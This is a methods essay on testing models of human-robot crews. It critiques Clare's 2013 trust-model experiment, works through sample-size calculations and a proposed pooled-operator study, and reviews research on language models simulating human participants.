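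A model that is off by about 3 seconds on a 20-second interaction can probably still show that one screen layout is much slower than another. But that error is larger than the 2.8 extra seconds per call that would cancel the benefit of pooling two operators. Averaging over many calls would help only if the model did not consistently overestimate or underestimate times. The researchers also removed failed attempts and extreme times before fitting the model, partly to exclude interruptions. That is sensible for studying a screen, but interruptions and second attempts cause many of the missed deadlines when a crew works against the clock. For now, a designer deciding whether to pool operators would do better to time a few dozen real takeovers.

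## Turning model predictions into experiments with people

Timing a few dozen takeovers would tell a designer how much time pooling adds to each call, but not whether a pooled crew waits less. To find that out, the designer has to record the model's forecast and then compare it with what people do. Clare (2013) did both in an MIT doctoral thesis, *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*. The results are more mixed than the abstract suggests, and the problems Clare ran into could easily arise in a test of any crew.

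### A model of trust that feeds back on itself

Clare's operators supervised four simulated vehicles: two search drones, a boat and an armed drone. The vehicles searched an area, tracked what they found and destroyed hostile targets if the operator approved. Scheduling software assigned the tasks. It produced fairly good searches but did not plan far ahead, so operators could improve on it by marking places to search and asking for a new schedule.

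The model is a system dynamics model, in which quantities such as trust change continuously and affect one another. Its main loop runs like this:

1. The operator sees, after a delay, how fast the vehicles are covering ground, and compares that with what they expected.
2. If the search falls short of expectations, the operator gradually loses trust in the scheduler.
3. An operator with less trust marks more places to search.
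4. The vehicles then cover ground faster, which narrows the gap and lets trust recover.

Two other loops modify this one. Operators gradually adjust their expectations towards what they see, so a disappointed operator eventually gets used to a slow search. Intervening also takes time, and once the operator is busy for more than about 70 per cent of the mission, each intervention helps less.

The search itself follows a simple rule:

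new ground per second = (vehicles' own speed + operator's contribution) × share of the area still unsearched.

The area had 4,150 cells, and the vehicles searched 2.9 cells a second by themselves. At a constant speed, the share covered in a 20-minute mission is 1 − e^(−speed × 1,200 ÷ 4,150), which is 57 per cent at 2.9 cells a second. In one trial mission, an operator who accepted every schedule and added nothing covered 56.2 per cent. The best operators in an earlier experiment raised the speed to about 4.9 cells a second, which gives 76 per cent. The worst operators made the search slower than it was without them, at 2.4 cells a second.

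Clare built the model from that earlier experiment, in which 30 people flew 60 missions. Operators marked 4.4 places to search every two minutes in the most successful missions, compared with 2.4 in the least successful. Operators who were less satisfied with the schedules tended to mark more places (a correlation of −0.39). The experiment had not measured trust, so Clare used satisfaction as a substitute. But operators rated their satisfaction after the mission, so intervening often may have lowered their ratings by showing them more of the scheduler's faults.

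If the model is right, some distrust is useful. Simulated operators did best when they began with trust of 25 to 50 per cent. Those with less trust overloaded themselves, and those with more did not correct the scheduler's mistakes.

### The predictions

Clare used the model to forecast the effect of three changes that an experimenter could make.

The main one was to let people read comments by earlier users before they started. The users who wrote the favourable comments had rated the schedules 12 per cent above average, and those who wrote the unfavourable ones had rated them 23 per cent below. Clare assumed that reading the comments would shift a newcomer's trust by the same percentages. This is a strong assumption, because the earlier users had formed their opinions by using the system, while a newcomer would only read six short quotations.

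Another change added a target line to the operator's graph of area covered. The experimenters told participants that the line showed the average of previous users, but half saw the earlier low performers' curve, which ended at 53.2 per cent, and half saw the high performers' curve, which ended at 76.6 per cent. The last change delayed the progress shown on the graph by two minutes.

| Change | What the model assumed | Predicted area covered |
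|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable comments | Initial trust 23% lower | 68.6% |
| No comments | No change | 62.7% |
| Favourable comments | Initial trust 12% higher | 60.3% |
| High target line instead of low | Expectations 56% higher | 67.5%, against 62.7% |
| Graph two minutes late | Operator notices changes after 130 s instead of 10 s | 63.1%, against 66.1% |

### What 48 people did

The participants were 48 students and researchers at MIT. Sixteen read favourable comments, 16 read unfavourable ones and 16 read none. Half of each group had the high target line. Everyone flew two 20-minute missions, one with the late graph and one without. Every two minutes, a small window prompted them to rate the system's performance, their expectations and their trust.

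The comments had no detectable effect on the area covered (p = 0.984). If comments had no effect, differences at least as large as those observed would occur about 98 per cent of the time.

The trust ratings help to explain why. Under the model's assumptions, readers of favourable comments should trust the scheduler about 45 per cent more than readers of unfavourable ones. The actual difference was 21 per cent before the missions and 24 per cent during them. Nearly all of this difference came from the favourable comments, because the unfavourable ones did not significantly lower trust compared with no comments.

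Unfavourable comments may also have done harm. In 14 missions the operator destroyed a wrong or forbidden target, and in 11 of those the operator had read unfavourable comments. Operators who read unfavourable comments were also slower to answer two of the five side tasks, and Clare thinks they may have had less attention left for the rules. A service that wanted to make its operators more sceptical would have to measure errors like these as well as area covered.

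Clare then looked separately at the 18 people who played video games at least once a week. Among them, the five who had read unfavourable comments covered an average of 66.0 per cent of the area, and the six who had read favourable ones covered 59.6 per cent. The difference is in the predicted direction and close to the predicted size, but it is statistically marginal (p = 0.086). The analysis also appears to count each person's two missions as separate results, so it treats 11 people as if they were 22.

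The players behaved as the model describes. After unfavourable comments, they asked for new schedules more often and marked more places to search. For the other 30 participants, the comments changed their trust ratings but not their actions or results, so the model's link between trust and intervention did not hold for most of the people tested.

The model's prediction depended on the high target line raising expectations, but people who saw it reported lower expectations than those who saw the low line, and 30 per cent less confidence in their own performance. In written comments, 79 per cent of the high-line group mentioned pressure or frustration, compared with 13 per cent of the low-line group. One person in the high-line group wrote that they gave up on the graph because they were always below the line. The area covered was practically the same in both groups (p = 0.961).

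The late graph made no significant difference to coverage either (p = 0.486). This is not surprising, because the map already showed operators which ground the vehicles had recently searched.

### Were the predictions validated?

The thesis's abstract states that the experiment validated the model's quantitative predictions. It reports that the 10 per cent improvement was among players, but omits that coverage was the same across all 48 participants. The chapter on the experiment qualifies this claim of validation with a "major caveat" that the predictions were accurate only for players.

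Even for players, the agreement is weak evidence. Clare notes that every prediction fell within one standard error of the players' average, but with five to seven people in a group, the standard errors are wide and many other predictions would also have fallen within them. Nothing in the model distinguishes people who play games from those who don't. Clare examined players separately after finding that they were less busy during missions and that chance had put more of them in the low-line group. Those are sensible reasons, but the survey also asked about age, gender, military service and television, any of which could have been used to split the participants. If there were no real effect, five independent splits would have a 41 per cent chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.1.

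Clare reran the model for the target line with expectations only 13 per cent higher instead of 56, and the new forecast fitted the results. However, the 13 per cent was how much the groups differed in the gap between expected and perceived performance, and that difference was not significant. Expectations had actually gone down. The new forecast's fit also doesn't test the model, because Clare adjusted the forecast after seeing the results.

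The experiment supported parts of the model's structure, but not its forecasts of what a designer gains by changing trust. People covered 63.0 per cent of the area on average, more than the operator who only accepted schedules, and did better than that operator in 80 of the 96 missions. Trust fell during missions when performance dropped below expectations, as the model assumes.

A designer planning a similar test can avoid some of these problems with little effort. A pilot with a few people would probably have shown that the high line lowered expectations and that unfavourable comments hardly changed trust, in time to find something better. If the model is supposed to apply to a subgroup, the designer should name that subgroup and recruit enough of its members before collecting data.

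### How many people a prediction needs

A forecast also tells researchers how many people to recruit. For a simple comparison of two separate groups, the usual approximation is

people per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ expected difference)².

The standard deviation measures how much individual results vary. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (the power).

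The players' standard deviations were 8.4 and 9.2 points, or about 8.8 when pooled. For the 6.4-point difference between their groups, the formula gives 15.7 × (8.8 ÷ 6.4)² ≈ 30 people per group. With groups of five and six people, the chance of detecting a real difference of that size is only about one in five.

The same calculation for the other predictions shows which of them the experiment could have tested:

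| Comparison | Difference in area covered | People needed per group | People in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable against favourable comments, predicted | 8.3 points | 18 | 16 |
| The same, as observed among players | 6.4 points | 30 | 5 and 6 |
| Unfavourable comments against none, predicted | 5.9 points | 35 | 16 |
| High against low target line, predicted | 4.8 points | 53 | 24 |
| Favourable comments against none, predicted | 2.4 points | 211 | 16 |

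These rough figures assume that everyone varies as much as the players did and that each person flies one mission. Clare's participants flew two, which makes each person's average somewhat steadier. Still, the experiment was large enough to detect only the biggest predicted difference, and only if the comments had changed trust as much as Clare assumed. Halving the expected difference quadruples the number of people needed.

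Other laboratories do this calculation before recruiting. *Robots with Attitudes* (2025) compared an agreeable robot with a disagreeable one. The researchers calculated that their main study needed 29 people per group for 95 per cent power. They recruited 68 people, lost five to technical faults and finished with groups of 30 and 33.

### A test of the pooled crew

The queueing model's forecast for two operators and 14 drones is more precise than most. Pooling should cut the average wait from 32 seconds to 22, unless it adds about 2.8 seconds or more to the average call. The following design would test this forecast, using assumed figures for people that a pilot study would replace.

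The experiment needs a third condition besides fixed and pooled crews. Suppose an operator takes four seconds to catch up on a drone that their partner handled last. About half the calls in a pooled crew are takeovers of this kind, so the average call grows by two seconds and the predicted wait rises to 29 seconds. A difference of three or four seconds would be very hard to detect, so the third condition makes takeovers slow on purpose. Whenever an operator takes over a drone from their partner, its controls stay locked for 12 seconds while the operator reads its recent history.

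| Condition | Time added to the average call | Predicted average wait | Predicted number of drones working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, seven drones each | 0 s | 32 s | 9.8 |
| Pooled | 0 s, if takeovers cost nothing | 22 s | 10.4 |
| Pooled, with locked takeovers | 6 s | 45 s | 8.8 |

If the model is right, the same pooled crew should do better than a fixed crew in one condition and worse in the other.

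**Participants.** The unit is the pair, because partners affect each other's results, and counting 24 pairs as 48 people would exaggerate the evidence. Each pair works under all three conditions. For comparisons within the same pairs, the formula becomes

pairs = 7.85 × (standard deviation of the differences ÷ expected difference)².

If the difference between conditions has a standard deviation of 15 seconds across pairs, detecting a 10-second gain takes 18 pairs, or about 20 after a correction for small samples. Three conditions can come in six orders, so 24 pairs would allow four pairs per order. If the pilot confirms that each takeover adds a four-second delay, comparing fixed crews with ordinary pooled crews would require well over 100 pairs. The researchers should then rely on the comparison with locked takeovers, where the predicted difference is much larger.

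**Events.** Each simulated drone works for a random time that averages 120 seconds, then stops at an obstacle that takes about 20 seconds to route around. The researchers draw all the working times in advance and reuse them in each condition, so that no condition gets more bursts of calls by luck. They rotate the map between conditions so that nobody recognises it. In pooled crews, the software gives the longest-waiting call to whoever is free. Letting operators choose would be more natural, but some of Gao's pooled pairs divided the robots between themselves, so they were no longer pooled crews. Sessions last 30 minutes, and the analysis leaves out the first five, when the queue is still building up.

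Before the main sessions, each pair practises until its times stop improving. The researchers then enter that pair's working speed into the model and publish the model's forecast before the pair continues.

**Measures.** The main measure is the average wait. The researchers also log how long each call takes and how many calls are takeovers, to check that pooling and locking changed what they were meant to change.

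**Refutation.** The hypothesis fails if pooled crews add less time per call than the break-even figure but still wait as long as fixed crews. It also fails if locked takeovers add more time than that figure but the crews wait no longer. In both cases, the whole confidence interval for the added time must lie on one side of the break-even figure. A non-significant difference in waits doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the study may have had too few pairs to detect a difference. The researchers should therefore state beforehand the smallest gain they care about, say five seconds, and count the forecast as wrong only if the confidence interval for the gain excludes a gain that large.

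If the hypothesis fails, the logs should help to show why. Operators may slow down when they are busy 87 per cent of the time, which would show up as longer calls whenever the queue is long. Or they may stop work to talk, which would leave gaps between calls.

### Measuring the whole crew

An experimenter who recorded only the area searched would probably miss the effect of pooling, because the model predicts that pooling keeps only 6 per cent more drones working but cuts the wait by almost a third. The study should also count the calls that miss the 30-second deadline.

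Averaging workload across the two operators can also hide one operator's overload. If one is busy 95 per cent of the time and the other 55 per cent, their average of 75 per cent looks tolerable. In Gao's experiment, the workload difference appeared mainly in the more heavily loaded partner, so researchers should report that person's workload separately.

Shared awareness needs a separate measure. The experimenter could use SAGAT, which means pausing the task and asking each operator privately which drones are waiting and who is handling drone 4. Both operators can be confident in their answers and still contradict each other, in which case the crew may leave a drone unattended.

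In a final session, the researchers could call one operator away for five minutes without warning. The remaining operator would already know something about all 14 drones in a pooled crew, but only seven in a fixed crew. The queueing model does not cover what people remember about a drone, so the researchers should label this session exploratory.

### Students, trained operators and real robots

Experiments with students can test whether a break-even point exists, because the queue works the same way whoever is answering. Students' takeover times are a poor guide to those of a particular rescue service, whose operators may have practised together for years. The designer can measure the service's takeover time with a few trained pairs and put it into the model once the model has passed its test.

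Training can also change attitudes. Five of Clare's participants had served in the military, and their trust in the scheduler afterwards averaged 0.8 on a scale from −28 to 44, compared with 14.3 for the rest. The group was tiny and the difference only marginally significant, but it is a reason not to assume that soldiers would respond to a scheduler as students do.

A simulator can replay the same calls for every crew, which isn't possible in the field. Field trials are better for checking the model's inputs: how often robots call, whether the calls come in bursts, and how long a takeover lasts in the rain with a poor radio link.

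Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, took an idea from simulation to a real robot. They trained software to decide when an exploring robot should request help, based on whether the robot was likely to manage alone and whether a person's help was likely to be useful. They first tested it on simulated users, which they had built from the behaviour of the 27 people in Jiang and colleagues' study of expertise. Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a four-legged robot outdoors while also checking pictures of objects it had found. The comparison was with a simple rule that sent an alert whenever the robot stopped or made no progress:

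| Effect of the learned policy, compared with the simple rule | Simulated novices | People |
|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 14% more | 14% more |
| Time to recover after an alert | 59% shorter | 21% shorter, not significant (p = 0.056) |

The gain in area carried over well from simulation to people, though the exact match is partly luck because the sites and missions differed. Most of the gain in recovery time did not carry over, because simulated users answered at once, whereas people had to finish looking at a picture first. With the learned policy, people also received fewer alerts (10.7 per session instead of 17.0) and reported less workload. Jiang and colleagues had predicted the direction of these effects but had not published a number to test, so the trial supports the policy more than it tests the simulation.

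Forecasts about a crew need the most caution when they depend on how quickly people respond, as the main result of the pooled-crew test does.

Some recent modelling studies do not include a new experiment. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) checks its predictions against effect sizes from a published meta-analysis of trust. This can expose a badly wrong model, but the modellers already know the published results, and averages over many studies are of little use for predicting the effect of a single change to one interface.

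Psychologists have gone further in automating the whole cycle. The *auto-psych* (2026) system proposes models of how people think, chooses an experiment, runs it online with 40 people per round, and then revises the models. Each person spends about three and a half minutes on the task and receives a dollar. Crew experiments take much longer. An experiment with 24 pairs takes 144 hours of participants' time if each person needs three hours in total for training and three sessions. Researchers can run only a few experiments like this, so it is useful to have a model choose the most informative conditions.

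### Simulated participants

Language models might make some of this cheaper by simulating people's answers. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, using 70 American survey experiments that had measured 469 effects. GPT-4's simulated answers correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not public before the model's training cutoff, so the model was not simply reproducing results from its training data.

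However, the simulations consistently overestimated how large the effects were, so sample sizes based on their results would be too small. If the simulated difference is twice the real one, a researcher who plans for 30 people per group needs 120.

*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found larger problems when models simulated the participants in 12 well-known psychology and economics experiments. Where people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed none or the opposite. When the direction was right, 54 per cent of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the size of the effect in people. Describing the simulated person in more detail improved some results and made others worse. Most of the ten models were small or inexpensive, so the best current models may do better.

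The two studies are compatible, because a model's predictions can correlate strongly with hundreds of real effects and still be badly wrong about the one a designer cares about. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) cites evidence that simulated answers also change with the wording of the instructions and the order of the options. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found hints of bias and a lack of depth in its judgements.

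None of these studies simulated an operator at a console. A language model answering questions about one drone does not have to look away from another, and its response time depends on the computer it runs on. If asked how long a takeover lasts, it would give a plausible number unrelated to human attention.

Simulated people are more useful for finding faults in a study before real people take part. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) creates 50 simulated participants with different backgrounds and examines their reasoning to see whether they understand a question the same way. In the pooled-crew test, this could show that some readers take "Who is handling drone 4?" to mean who handled it last.

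Models can also suggest ideas to test. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) searched for psychological theories using only behaviour from Centaur, a language model trained on data from 160 experiments, and then tested the theories on ten human experiments that it had held back. Researchers who already have some human data can combine it with simulated answers. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when this makes an estimate more precise and how to divide a budget between human and simulated data. The method still needs real participants, and for a crew the simulated data would have to come from something that represents waiting and attention, such as a queueing model.
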